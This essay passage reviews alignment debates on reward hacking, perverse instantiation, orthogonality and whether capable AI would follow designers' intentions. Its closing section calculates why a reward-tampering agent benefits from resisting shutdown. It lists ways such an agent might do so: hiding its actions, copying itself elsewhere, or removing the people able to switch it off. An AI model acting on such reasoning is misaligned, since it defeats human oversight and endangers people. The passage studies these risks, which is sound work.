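
The disconnection case suggests that a machine needs a definition of winning that refers to events outside its counter if it is to leave the counter alone, but that the definition doesn't have to be correct. Designers could therefore prevent wireheading and still fail to specify what they want.

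### Perverse instantiation

The disconnecting machine's behavior is what Bostrom calls perverse instantiation. Wolf-Brenner's *Make Us Smile! AI and the Violation of Human Intentions* takes the definition from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*: the AI satisfies the criteria of its final goal in a way that violates the intentions of the programmers who set it. A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake.

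*Superintelligence 12*, a reading group post on Bostrom's book, describes an AI whose goal is to make people smile. The AI might manipulate their facial muscles or brain chemistry instead of making them happy. According to the post's summary of Bostrom, the AI does know what people meant, but its goal is to make them smile, not to do what they meant. *Wouldn't a superintelligence be smart enough to avoid misunderstanding our instructions?* makes the same point about an AI told to eradicate cancer, which could succeed by killing everything that might develop the disease.

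The word "perverse" may suggest malice. A commenter on the reading-group post points out that genies in stories twist wishes on purpose, to prove a point about rash wishes. The disconnecting machine does not act out of spite, and would play chess if that met its definition more often. Bostrom also counts wireheading as a possible perverse instantiation of the goal of maximizing a reward signal. The machine that edits its counter and the machine that disconnects its opponents each satisfy their own criteria, which differ from each other and from what the designers wanted.

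Wolf-Brenner asks what "intention" means in Bostrom's definition. Bostrom explains it as what the programmers meant when they wrote the code, but they may not have meant anything precise. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, asks what would count under the goal "maximize paperclips". It is unclear whether staples, C-clamps, clips 20 nanometres long, or clips so flimsy they would snap in use qualify. A programmer who wrote that goal probably had no opinion about most of these.

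The premise that an agent can know what its designers intended is therefore only partly true, because they may not have intended anything in a given case. This does not give the intended goal special standing, since an agent can't follow an intention that nobody had. In the disconnection case the intention is clear enough, because the designers would object as soon as they saw the games.

When people have a definite goal, an AI could infer it from what they do, but a single action is not enough. In an example from the Future of Life Institute (2017), an AI that watches a firefighter rescue a baby from a fire might conclude that she was freezing and wanted the heat, or that she did it for exercise. Observing many people in many situations should rule out such explanations. But an AI that learns people's goals need not adopt them. The institute compares this to knowing what your least favourite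 politicians want without sharing their goals.

### Contraception and a badly drafted bonus

People can be just as unmoved by facts about where their own motives came from. Natural selection favoured sexual desire because it led to children. Someone who learns this doesn't usually conclude that they ought to stop using contraception, because learning why they have a desire doesn't give them a new one.

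The comparison is limited because natural selection is not a designer and intended nothing, so a couple using contraception is not ignoring anyone's wishes. The example still supports the third premise, because the couple can know exactly what selection favoured and still have no motive to pursue it. It also counts against the assumption that an agent will want whatever its training rewarded, since few people want to maximize their number of descendants.

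An employee is a closer comparison, because an employer does have intentions. Suppose a software company pays a saleswoman €500 for every signed contract and forgets to exclude contracts that customers cancel the next day. She could ask her friends to sign and then cancel. She knows that the company wants lasting customers, and like most people in her position, she doesn't do it.

The saleswoman has reasons to respect the purpose of the bonus scheme that don't come from understanding it. She could lose her job, she may like her colleagues, and she probably thinks fraud is wrong. She had these concerns before the company wrote the scheme. If she cared about nothing except the bonus, knowing what the company wanted would only help her avoid getting caught.

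The charge of projection is fair if someone assumes an AI has the saleswoman's other concerns without asking where it would have got them. But the defenders also assume that the AI cares only about the proxy. An agent with several concerns could have a reason to respect what its designers meant, as the saleswoman does. The argument shows only that this reason has to come from something the agent already cares about.

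### Whose standard makes it a hack?

Roff (2020), in *Expected Utilitarianism*, makes a similar point by comparing a reinforcement learner to a hedonistic act utilitarian, who judges every act by the pleasure it produces. When the learner finds an unforeseen way to get reward, its designers call this a hack, but the instruction to maximize reward permits and even encourages it. The behaviour is bad only by some outside standard, such as what the designers wanted.

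Roff's human example comes from Jeremy Bentham, who held that the simple game of pushpin is as good as poetry if it gives as much pleasure. If a father plays pushpin and ignores his children, people who say he ought to be with them are judging him by something other than his pleasure. Roff also discusses the delusion box, whose use Ring and Orseau called undesirable because the agents no longer maximize their utility in the true environment. Roff replies that the true environment or true utility function "may be something that the agent does not in fact find rewarding".

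The comparison with pleasure fits a reward maximiser better than a utility agent such as the disconnecting chess machine, which does not pursue anything like pleasure. But Roff's remark about the word "true" applies to both. The designers may call a checkmate a true win and a disconnection a false one, while the machine's utility function gives them equal value.

Roff also invokes David Hume's argument that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is. Even if an agent works out an objective function for itself, it does not follow that the agent ought to act on it. By the same reasoning, the specified objective has no special authority either. The disconnecting machine is not being loyal to its instructions, and it has no duty to follow their exact wording. The defenders' argument predicts what the machine will do but does not establish what it should do.

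### Intelligence and final goals

The argument would fail if a sufficiently intelligent agent had to end up with good goals. Bostrom denies this in his orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. He uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and working out how to reach an end. He allows some exceptions, such as a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid, which might not stay intelligent for long. But he sees no contradiction in a superintelligence whose only goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

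The orthogonality thesis draws support from Hume's view that beliefs cannot motivate action without some desire. The third premise applies this view to beliefs about what designers want. Bostrom argues that the thesis could hold even if Hume was wrong. An agent might have standing desires strong enough to override any motive that came from a belief. It might be extremely intelligent but never acquire the beliefs that motivate. It might also be so alien that it had nothing corresponding to human beliefs and desires.

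In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defends a narrower version by considering what rejecting it would imply. If no highly capable agent could have some goal G, then a human society would fail to build one even with a million years, huge resources and a strong motive, which could be as simple as a threat from a powerful being. No pattern of reinforcement learning could train such an agent either. Armstrong finds these claims extraordinarily strong.

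One of Armstrong's arguments is weaker than it looks. He observes that any measurable goal G can be paired with a reward signal, and that AIXI would then be the best possible agent at pursuing G. But AIXI maximizes the signal, so if it could control the signal directly, as Ring and Orseau's reward maximiser can, it would no longer need to achieve G. Armstrong's other theoretical example avoids this problem. In it, an imaginary supercomputer outside the universe predicts the results of actions and advises an obedient agent on how to achieve G.

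Bostrom's thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, and neither he nor Armstrong claims that all combinations are equally likely. Bostrom notes that giving a superintelligence some particular goal might be difficult in practice. Armstrong points out that designers will aim for a narrow range of goals, and that they may give an AI exactly the goals they specified and realize only later that they wanted something else.

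According to Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, the philosopher Peter Railton argues that the ability to respond well to evidence and the ability to respond well to moral considerations may depend on each other as they develop. Railton cites the cognitive deficits of psychopaths. If he is right, it may be hard, though possible, to build a very intelligent system that lacks moral abilities. Dung replies that moral ability is not the same as a moral goal. A superintelligence could write the world's best ethics papers and not care about their conclusions. To refute the orthogonality thesis, an opponent would have to show that an agent can't acquire certain abilities without having certain final goals.

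### Müller and Cannon's two kinds of intelligence

In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) argue that people who warn about superintelligence use the word "intelligence" in two senses. The claim that a machine could escape human control depends on general intelligence, which is like human intelligence but greater. The claim that it could have any goal depends on instrumental intelligence, which serves a fixed goal without questioning it. Müller and Cannon accept each claim in its own sense, but say that the two cannot be combined into a valid argument.

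Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved version of AlphaGo, the Go-playing program. Those who fear such a machine expect it to realize that it could win by bribing its opponent and that it cannot win if someone turns it off. They don't expect it to realize that superior play is more honourable than bribery, or that some things matter more than winning. Müller and Cannon find it arbitrary to expect the first kind of insight but not the second. An adult playing chess with a young child, for example, may let the child win because the adult sees that the point is for both of them to enjoy the game.

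The disconnecting machine seems open to the same objection. If it can reason far enough beyond the game to attack a stranger's internet connection, it might also be able to consider what the game is for.

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, argues that a superintelligent machine can consider any thought that a person can, but need not believe it. Greater intelligence makes some beliefs less likely, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. Take the statement that killing all humans has negative utility, other things being equal. If the Go machine measures utility in games won, and the killing does not affect that number, the statement is false. If "negative utility" means more suffering and less pleasure in the world, the machine can agree that the statement is true and still not care. Similarly, the chess machine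 could agree that people consider disconnection an unfair way to win, without caring.

To replace a goal with a better one, an agent needs some standard for "better". *Machines learning values* (Petersen, 2020) describes this as a general puzzle about how any intelligent system could learn its final values. Häggström's paperclip maximiser uses the goal it already has as its standard, as Gandhi does when offered the pill.

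A machine that values paperclips might still change its goal under threat, like Omohundro's defeated military system. In Häggström's example, a more powerful AI will maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if the machine agrees to the change, and destroy every paperclip it comes across if the machine refuses. The machine agrees for the sake of the paperclips, so even its reasoning for giving up its goal is instrumental, and Häggström doubts that there is any other kind.

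Müller and Cannon's best evidence is that people revise their goals. Someone brought up to count grains of sand could think it over and stop. Häggström attributes this flexibility to confusion, since people don't know clearly what their final goals are and may not have any. Dung suggests that the right human comparison is with basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which people do not revise. Hunger strikers are a partial exception, but they refuse food for a cause that matters more to them, which is consistent with the third premise. People usually have other goals by which to judge the one in question.

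The disagreement is therefore partly about whether a superintelligence would have a single fixed objective or a mixture of concerns like a person's. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a paperclip maximiser couldn't rise above its narrow outlook and adopt a worthier goal. Häggström replied that its goal would then never have been to maximise paperclips, but to make them until something worthier came along. He admits that this is somewhat circular, because it assumes that a stable goal of the first kind is possible. The premise that an agent chooses by the objective it has is similarly safe because it is nearly a definition, but it doesn't establish whether a real machine has such an objective.

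### If grasping a reason could motivate

Some philosophers reject Hume's separation of belief and motive. Immanuel Kant held that a more rational being would better understand what is moral and be more strongly motivated to do it. If he was right, a machine could acquire a new motive just by understanding why it was wrong to turn people into paperclips.

According to Häggström, this would require an objectively true morality that any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover and, on discovering it, would be compelled to act on. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and is sceptical of it, but accepts that it would defeat most of his reply to Müller and Cannon. Two of the ideas behind it have substantial support. Dung cites a 2020 survey in which about 65% of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism, the view that there are objective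 moral truths. About 41% favoured moral internalism, the view that a sincere moral judgement necessarily brings some motivation. The share who hold both may be much lower, because moral realists are more likely than others to reject internalism.

Dung argues that internalism would not make a machine safe even if it were true. A professor of ethics might give excellent advice and feel no inclination to follow it. Most internalists don't deny that such a person could exist, but they say he isn't making genuine moral judgements when he calls something wrong. They could say the same of a superintelligence that called killing wrong and then killed everyone, but that would not have prevented the killing.

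This is a good reply to a view about what counts as a moral judgement, but it does not refute the stronger claim that full moral understanding produces a motive. Bostrom answers that claim by saying that an agent could be superb at planning and still lack whatever faculty such understanding requires. Nobody has shown that a superintelligence must have this faculty.

A moral machine might not do what its designers meant. Roff imagines a misanthrope who secretly enjoys pinching people. A machine that served the misanthrope's intentions would help plan the pinching, while a moral machine would refuse. Häggström takes a more alarming case from Bostrom. If the true morality required as much pleasure as possible, a moral superintelligence would have reason to rearrange all the matter it could reach, including human beings, into whatever form produces the most pleasure. Bostrom suggested a compromise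 that would set aside the Milky Way for people.

### Petersen's case for the designers

Petersen's argument gives the designers a more direct role. Programmers can't settle every detail of a goal like "maximize paperclips" in advance, so Petersen argues that a superintelligence with any but the simplest goal has to learn what its goal is. It can't do this by consulting a further goal, because that would then be its real goal. Petersen proposes that it looks for coherence among its beliefs and possible goals, much as Scrooge works out what he really wants from life rather than merely swapping one desire for another.

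Coherence has to extend over time, because an agent that plans relies on later versions of itself to carry on with its goal. Software can be copied, split and rewritten, so there may be no sharp line between a later version of an agent and a separate descendant that shares its goal. Petersen thinks there is also no sharp line between the machine and its designers, who aimed it at their goal just as it aims its successors at its own. When it works out what "maximize paperclips" means, it should therefore look for a goal that continues theirs. It can guess why people want paperclips, and this will steer it towards making useful ones.

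This challenges the first premise of the defenders' argument. If the machine does not yet have a definite objective, it has nothing to follow instead of the designers' intention, and that intention helps determine what its objective is. Petersen then extends the reasoning to other people's goals, since the designers' aims also grew out of the aims of others. He thinks a machine that tried to make all these goals cohere would be reasoning ethically. He puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30%.

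The step from successors to predecessors is the weakest. An agent has a practical reason to care what its successors want, because they will affect whether it achieves its goal. It has no such reason to share its predecessors' wishes. A farmer's daughter may know exactly what her parents hoped for and owe them a great deal, and still become a violinist. Petersen also mentions that the philosopher Allan Gibbard objected to a related view by arguing that a perfectly coherent Caligula could aim to maximize suffering.

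Petersen's argument also applies only to incomplete goals. He accepts that a precise goal, such as making as many clips as possible from one alloy in one shape, might need no interpretation, and that people would then be "in serious trouble". The chess machine's goal is precise in this way. Its definition of a win includes a lost connection, so the machine has no gap to fill by asking what its designers had in mind. The designers could have left a gap on purpose and told the machine to fill it by finding out what they wanted. Its objective would then refer to their intention, and according to the defenders' own premises it would have a motive to play chess.

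## Whether an AI that understands us would do what we mean

It sounds simple to give a machine the goal its designers intended by telling it to find out what they want and then do it. How simple this is depends largely on whether the machine already understands its designers when they set its goal. Defenders of the Lebowski theorem rely on the apparent simplicity when they criticize the refusal argument.

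### "Winning" and "catastrophe"

The defenders in *The Lebowski Theorem* argue that if refusing to tamper is easy, alignment can't be very hard. If designers can write a goal of "winning a game of chess" that a very clever machine can't find a way around, they should be able to do the same for "cause no catastrophe". If they can't, the defenders say, reward hacking is at least as likely as a disaster in which the machine turns all the matter in the solar system into memory to store a bigger count of wins.

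The post's reply is that one failed safeguard could be enough. For example, if a machine needs 50 safeguards and each has an independent 95% chance of holding, the chance that they all hold is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. The definition of winning is only one more thing to encode, so the most likely result is a machine that refuses to tamper but isn't safe.

The defenders can make the same calculation. If there are 50 ways to tamper and the goal has to rule out each one separately, the chance that it rules out all of them is also about 8%, so the machine will probably tamper. Counting possible failures therefore doesn't favor either side.

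The critics' stronger point is that a goal need not rule out tampering one method at a time. A utility function that scores the games themselves, rather than reports of them, rules out every kind of false count, even if its definition of a win is faulty. A safeguard against catastrophe, by contrast, has to be right about which outcomes are catastrophic. Designers are also more likely to notice tampering than a missing safeguard, which they may not discover until the disaster happens. A machine that sets its own score to the maximum and stops working is useless, so its owners will rebuild it, much as Lenat moved Eurisko's reward code out of its reach.

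But this leaves out the part of the defenders' proposal in which the machine asks when it isn't sure. That single general safeguard could replace all fifty, because the machine would use its own understanding of what people would object to. Researchers were arguing about whether designers could use a machine's understanding in this way long before the post appeared.

### Smiles and smiley faces

In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) thought laws for robots would fail because they are ambiguous, and he worried about a "super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes". He wanted to give machines emotions instead. Relatively simple machines would first learn to recognize happiness in human faces, voices and body language. Designers would then hard-wire the result into more intelligent machines, so that human happiness reinforced whatever those machines had been doing. Hibbard noticed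 that a machine that maximized average happiness might benefit from the deaths of unhappy people, so he recommended a mother's love for each of her children as a better model.

In May 2003, Yudkowsky objected on a mailing list that drugging people would satisfy such a machine, and so would "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins". He said the design would appear to work until the machine could replace humans with mannequins. Hibbard (2003) replied in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* that an intelligent mind would build a model of the world in which happiness goes with family life, freedom, friends and meaningful work. He compared this with a baby, which at first values warmth and milk and later values its mother in a much richer way. He added that he valued the sound of happiness in his wife's voice but had never thought of replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

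Hibbard expected this to happen in any truly intelligent AI, but all his examples are of humans. A machine that learned how family life makes people smile could use that knowledge to make families happy or to find easier ways of producing smiles. Hibbard doesn't explain why a machine that started out valuing smiles would prefer to make families happy.

Yudkowsky returned to the proposal in a 2006 draft, asking whether a machine built this way would cover the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiley faces. In *Re: Two draft papers*, Hibbard (2006) complained that this assumed a very poor implementation. He wrote that by the time anyone could build a superintelligence, it would recognize human expressions better than a person does and would not mistake molecular smiley faces for them. He also pointed to a newer design, in which the machine keeps updating its idea of happiness and checks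 that the people it currently recognizes agree with it.

Yudkowsky took up this reply in *Magical Categories* (2008). In a 2011 passage that *The Lebowski Theorem* quotes, he imagines training an AI on camera images. The trainers mark a smiling man and a smiling woman as positive, and a frowning woman, a cat and a mountain as negative. Even a million examples like these don't determine how the AI will classify a molecular smiley face, because none of them shows one. If the trainers somehow excluded such faces, the AI would still fill the galaxy with as many smiling human faces as the available matter allowed.

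Hibbard and Yudkowsky disagree about what would count as fooling the machine. The machine could tell a molecular face from a human one perfectly well and still have a goal that either one would satisfy. Treating them alike is a mistake only by the standard the designers had in mind, and the training examples fit many other standards equally well.

The two sides came closer in the *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI* (2012). At the time, Luke Muehlhauser ran the Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky worked. Hibbard argued that a machine intelligent enough to threaten humanity's existence is intelligent enough to learn human values. Muehlhauser broadly agreed but replied that "capability does not imply motivation". He compared getting the first superintelligence to learn human values and maximize them with making the first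 atomic bomb explode in the shape of an elephant.

Hibbard thought the target was larger than that. He argued that every reasonable person gives human extinction the lowest possible value, so a range of imperfect ways to combine people's values would all rule it out. This is close to the defenders' instruction to avoid catastrophe. Muehlhauser answered that some people consider other fates worse than extinction, and that the machine would still need to know what counts as a human. He also mentioned *With Folded Hands*, a science fiction story about robots whose prime directive is to serve and obey people and guard them from harm. Hibbard replied that people value liberty and that the robots in the story do not respect it. Respecting liberty requires much more than avoiding extinction. Muehlhauser then listed other futures people would hate, such as machines lobotomizing everyone or keeping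 people in zoos, and a rule against extinction would permit all of them.

In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Hibbard accepted that his original proposal might lead machines to alter people so that they showed more happiness, which he called a form of wireheading. He also described a chicken-and-egg problem: learning human values takes a powerful AI, but a powerful AI needs to know those values before it can be ethical.

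His solution is to separate learning from acting. The first system watches people interact with each other and with a large number of separate assistants. It builds a model of the world, including the people in it, reports the model and does nothing else. A second system then uses the model to decide how to act. It asks the N modelled people to score each possible future between 0 and 1, and takes the average:

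utility of a future = (sum of the N people's scores) / N.

The result depends on when the people give their scores. If the machine used the scores they would give in that future, it could raise its utility by operating on their brains until everyone gave a 1. Hibbard therefore has it use the scores they would give as they were at the end of the learning stage. If those people give a future of compulsory brain surgery an average of 0.1, its utility is 0.1, even if everyone would give it a 1 after the surgery.

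### Loosemore's incoherent machine

Richard Loosemore, a researcher at Wells College, thought such disaster stories made no sense. His example was an AI that is told to maximize human pleasure and puts everyone on a dopamine drip. He argued that a machine that had always been confused enough to interpret its instructions this way would never have become powerful.

Loosemore developed the argument in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (2014), a paper about scenarios in which machines cause disaster even though their programmers meant them to be friendly. He concluded that these scenarios are logically incoherent. According to the essay version, *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, a real machine of this kind would most likely notice the incoherence in its design and modify itself to become more stable and probably safer.

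In later comments, Loosemore objected that his opponents imagine a machine that reasons absurdly about one subject and brilliantly about all others. It ignores people's protests and everything they have written about happiness, but makes no such mistakes when it plots to stop people from switching it off. He thought his opponents needed to show how such a machine could work. He denied arguing that a machine too stupid to understand "be friendly" must be too stupid to be dangerous.

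Loosemore gave the example of a gardening AI that has to pick strawberries. Its planning system becomes certain that the AI must use a flamethrower, although everything else the AI knows implies that only smears of charcoal will reach the kitchen. If the AI goes ahead, it is treating its planning system as incapable of error. Loosemore called this the doctrine of logical infallibility and considered it ludicrous to expect of a superintelligence. He reports in *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?* that Omohundro readily agreed that the doctrine was implicit in the designs they were discussing.

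One objection is that Loosemore makes his claim true by definition, since he refuses to call any machine that makes this mistake superintelligent. Loosemore replied that the objection fails if there are substantive reasons to put the two kinds of machine in different categories. This is fair, but his strawberry example differs from the dopamine drip. Charcoal fails the gardener's own goal, which was to deliver strawberries. If the other machine's goal is to raise a number that goes up with dopamine, the drip achieves it. "This plan produces the most dopamine" and "people would hate this plan" can both be true, so there is no contradiction for the machine to notice. Even if it decided to improve its design, it would judge the improvement by dopamine, just as Gandhi judges the pill by his present desires.

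Loosemore has a stronger case if the machine stores its goal as the words "make people happy" and has to work out what they mean. Putting people on a dopamine drip would then be a bad interpretation, and what the machine knew about people would count as evidence against it. His critics mostly had in mind a utility function written in code and kept separate from whatever the machine learned later, so they and Loosemore were partly disagreeing about how people would build AI.

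### The first program and what it becomes

Rob Bensinger, who also worked at MIRI, answered Loosemore in a 2013 essay called "The genie knows, but doesn't care". He accepted that a superintelligence would understand people's values, perhaps better than they do. But he argued that programmers write only a much simpler first program, which then improves itself until it is superintelligent, and that they have to give this first program a utility function before it can understand them.

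One suggestion is to tell the first program to replace its goal with a better one once it is clever enough to understand what people meant. Bensinger, in a passage quoted in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, replies that someone has to code that instruction too, and at that stage "there's no ghost in the machine to know exactly what we mean". The programmers must describe what a better goal would look like. If their description is slightly wrong, the machine will adopt the wrong goal, and it may eventually understand their mistake but have no motive to correct it.

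This is a better answer to the defenders' dilemma than counting safeguards. Omohundro's chess machine avoids tampering because its utility function referred to winning from the beginning, not because it understands chess deeply. Programmers can give it that goal because the rules of chess are short and exact. No one has comparable rules for "catastrophe". A machine may later learn what the word means, but by then it already has a goal and, as Omohundro argued, a reason to protect it.

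However, Bensinger's answer assumes that AI will understand us well enough to be useful only when it is too late. In 2010 Yudkowsky praised a remark that controlling Earth's destiny is "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English". If that were true, a machine that could follow the defenders' instruction would already be almost too powerful to correct. *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* quotes Bensinger's later admission that he and Yudkowsky had not predicted that AI would reach the language ability of GPT-3 or GPT-4 before it could match people in general science.

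### Understanding before goals

Developers first train a large language model to predict an enormous amount of human writing, a stage called pre-training, and then train it to behave as an assistant. Its grasp of words such as "honest" and "harmful" comes mostly from pre-training, so the developers can use those words when they decide what it should do, whereas Bensinger's programmers had to define everything themselves.

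The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell made an argument like Loosemore's in the 2023 Munk debate on AI risk. She was responding to a scenario in which an AI told to fix climate change decides to eliminate humans because they cause the carbon emissions. She called this the "fallacy of dumb superintelligence", the mistake of supposing that a machine could surpass people in every respect but lack the common sense to understand why they made the request.

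In *The (partial) fallacy of dumb superintelligence*, Seth Herd agrees with only part of Mitchell's argument. A machine can understand a request without having the goal of carrying it out, so the argument doesn't show that alignment is easy. But Herd thinks alignment researchers were wrong to ignore the machine's understanding altogether. They feared that an AI might improve so suddenly that it would escape before anyone could adjust its goals, so the goals would have to be set before it learned anything. Deep networks improve fairly predictably, at least until they reach roughly human level or begin to direct their own learning. Herd argues that developers can therefore pause training when a system understands people reasonably well but is not yet dangerous, and give it a goal then.

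One of Herd's examples is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge a model's responses and training makes the preferred kind more common. A limited set of judgements affects behavior in many other situations because the model already has the relevant concepts and training only has to select among them. Herd doesn't consider this method promising by itself and has more hope for two others. In one, developers could build an agent around a language model and state its main goals in plain English. In the other, proposed by the researcher Steve Byrnes, they could get a system to think about an idea such as human flourishing, record which of its internal units are active, and wire those units into the part that assigns value.

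All of these methods set the goal after the system has acquired the concept but before it becomes too powerful to correct. Hibbard's two-stage design follows the same order. Herd admits that the methods would produce only a loose match with human values at first, and that further learning, self-modification or unfamiliar circumstances might destroy that match. The pause also has to come after the system understands enough to interpret the goal, but before it understands so much that it may be able to resist a change to the goals it has already formed.

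### What GPT-4 was supposed to prove

People often call MIRI's reply to language models a retreat. In the usual version of this charge, MIRI predicted that AI would not understand human values, and when GPT-4 did understand them, MIRI claimed that the hard part had always been getting it to care. Matthew Barnett, in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), rejects this version, since MIRI never said that a superintelligence would lack understanding. He makes a narrower criticism, which depends on distinguishing three achievements:

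| Achievement | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Understanding | The AI knows which outcomes people value |
| Specifying | People have a function they can query, which judges outcomes about as well as a person would |
| Caring | The AI acts to bring about the outcomes that the function rates highly |

An AI can understand human values without giving anyone a usable specification of them, because it might lie or say nothing. According to Barnett, GPT-4 came close to providing such a specification. It answered ethical questions sensibly and usually did what he meant rather than what he literally asked for. He suggests that developers could ask a later model whether an outcome was good and use its answers as that specification. He does not claim that this would make any machine care whether outcomes are good.

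Barnett argues that MIRI used to think it was difficult both to specify what we want and to make an AI care about it, and should now admit that the first is easier than it thought. He cites a 2017 talk in which MIRI's Nate Soares used a scene from Disney's *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse orders an enchanted broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. Soares called this fairly realistic and first blamed what Mickey had left out of the broom's objective. But MIRI's technical agenda from the same year, which Barnett also quotes, says that a system intelligent enough to work out the intended goals must still be built to pursue them. Soares has said that most of the problem is pointing a powerful mind at anything at all, and a smaller part is choosing what to point it at.

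Barnett's historical claim seems right insofar as MIRI's older examples often involve a badly written objective, and GPT-4 made that mistake look easier to avoid. A language model asked whether people would want a galaxy full of molecular smiley faces will answer no. Yudkowsky thought training examples would leave that case unsettled.

It is less clear that such a model would be a safe function to maximize. Suppose it judges plans correctly 99.9% of the time. A person who asks it about one ordinary plan will probably get a good answer. But a powerful optimizer might consider a million plans and carry out the one with the highest score. About a thousand scores would be wrong, and if even one disastrous plan scored higher than every good plan, the optimizer would choose it. Judging as well as an average person may be enough for giving advice but not for guiding such an optimizer. Barnett considers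 a higher standard unreasonable and inconsistent with the one in Yudkowsky's older essays. That may be a fair reply to Yudkowsky, but it wouldn't make the optimizer's choice safer.

In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett allows that GPT-4 might understand morality without caring about it, or might be lying about its motives, but he finds it more plausible that its good behavior generalizes well. He adds that this doesn't immediately show that AI smarter than people will be easy to align.

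### Whether human concepts lead to human-like motives

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith accepts that an AI can know what "honesty" means without being honest, but he thinks that learning the concept early makes it more likely to shape the AI's motives. His essay, written shortly before he joined Anthropic, responds to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that current training methods will produce machines with strange and inhuman drives.

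This weakens the comparison with contraception. Natural selection could not have made people want to maximize their genetic success as such, because nobody had that idea until long after human desires had formed. If an AI learns about helpfulness during pre-training, later training can make use of that idea.

Carlsmith also points out that fairly simple training has produced good behavior in many situations the training did not cover. He criticizes people who count each strange episode, such as the hostile behavior of Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023, as evidence that alignment is hard, but don't count the good behavior as evidence that it is easy. He still expects that people would find current systems' motives quite alien if they really understood how the systems make decisions, and that these motives would sometimes produce alien behavior.

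Carlsmith thinks this need not be fatal, and his main reason is relevant to the claim that one failed safeguard is enough. Yudkowsky and Soares worry about an AI that pushes its values as far as they will go, so that a small flaw in them could ruin the result. Carlsmith would rather build an AI that follows instructions and refuses any chance to seize power. Its motives don't have to match human values exactly, as long as they make it refuse in the dangerous situations it actually meets. He compares such an AI to image recognition software, which makes some mistakes no person would make but can still be reliable enough for practical use.

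The comparison suggests that an AI's motives needn't be perfectly accurate, but it is less reassuring about how often the AI can fail. A program that mislabels one cat in a thousand is still useful, but if an AI accepts one in a thousand opportunities to take over, people may not get a chance to correct it. Carlsmith himself thinks it would be extremely dangerous to rely on alien motives in machines smarter than people, and wants any period of relying on them to be short.

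Early understanding also means that training can reinforce more than one goal. Suppose the designers of the online chess machine start with a language model, which knows what a fair game is and that players sometimes exploit a badly written scoring rule. If they reward it whenever the counter goes up, its honest wins fit both "play chess well" and "do whatever raises the counter". Winning by disconnecting its opponent fits only the second, so each reward for such a win pushes the model away from the goal its designers intended, even though it understood that goal from the start.

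## Whether an agent that controls its reward would be harmless

If training does produce an agent that wants reward, and the agent becomes able to set its own reward signal, it may set the signal to the maximum and still want to keep it there. The harmlessness claim is that the agent will set its signal and do nothing worse, because setting the signal is much easier than turning the Earth into paperclips. This assumes that an agent that tampers with its signal has no use for catastrophe, but an agent that wants to keep its signal at the maximum may have a use for both.

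### What effort costs the agent

A reward maximiser has no reason to avoid difficult work except that it may take longer or fail. Michael Cohen, then a doctoral student at Oxford, made this point in *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an episode of the podcast Hear This Idea. When the interviewer suggested that an agent could seal off its surroundings to stop people from interfering, Cohen asked what would happen if a comet came. People feel that using energy is bad, but it is unclear how anyone would build that feeling into an agent that only maximises reward. The agent will build defences against comets if they would cut its chance of losing a million years of maximum reward from one in a million to one in ten million.

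A penalty for effort, such as a small deduction of reward for each unit of energy used, would stop affecting the agent once it fixed its reward signal at the maximum, because the penalty arrives through that signal. To make an agent that stays lazy after tampering, designers would have to make the procedure it uses to compare plans count effort against a plan. Bach's word "bother" suits an agent of that kind, but superintelligence doesn't imply that an AI would be built this way.

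### The value of staying switched on

Suppose an agent has fixed its reward at 1 per step and will keep receiving it until someone shuts it down. Let q be the chance of a shutdown after each step. Let γ be the discount factor, which is the weight the agent gives to a reward one step from now compared with the same reward today. The expected value of its situation is

value = 1 + γ(1 − q) + γ²(1 − q)² + … = 1 / (1 − γ(1 − q)).

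With a discount factor of 0.999 and a 1% risk of shutdown per step, this comes to about 91. If the agent can cut the risk to 0.01%, the value rises to about 909. So even an agent with complete control of its reward signal can increase the value about ten times by making it harder for people to switch it off.

An attempt to cut the risk could fail. Suppose that if it does, people shut the agent down before it receives any more reward. The last column of the table gives the chance of success above which the attempt is worth making.

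| Discount factor | Value at 1% risk | Value at 0.01% risk | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (values only the present step) | 1 | 1 | Never worth making |
| 0.9 | 9.2 | 10.0 | 92% |
| 0.99 | 50 | 99 | 51% |
| 0.999 | 91 | 909 | 10% |
| 0.9999 | 99 | 5,000 | 2% |

An agent with a short horizon has little to gain and would need to be nearly sure of success, while a patient one would accept very poor odds. These figures explain why an agent might act, but they don't predict how. It might reduce the risk of being shut down by hiding what it has done, copying itself to another computer, becoming so useful that nobody wants to switch it off, or getting rid of the people who could.

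A commenter on *The Lebowski Theorem* expects people to turn off an AI within a few days if it hacks its reward directly. If the AI first builds a second AI to maximize its reward, the commenter says, it can "sit at max reward until the sun burns out". Ring and Orseau's reward maximiser has the same reason to protect itself, unlike Menezes's inert program.

### Hackable rewards as a safety valve

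A more careful version of the harmlessness claim is that hackable rewards could keep an AI from becoming dangerous during training. No AI starts out superintelligent. If a half-trained system finds a way to hack its reward, it has no further need to become smarter, so it may never become capable of serious damage.

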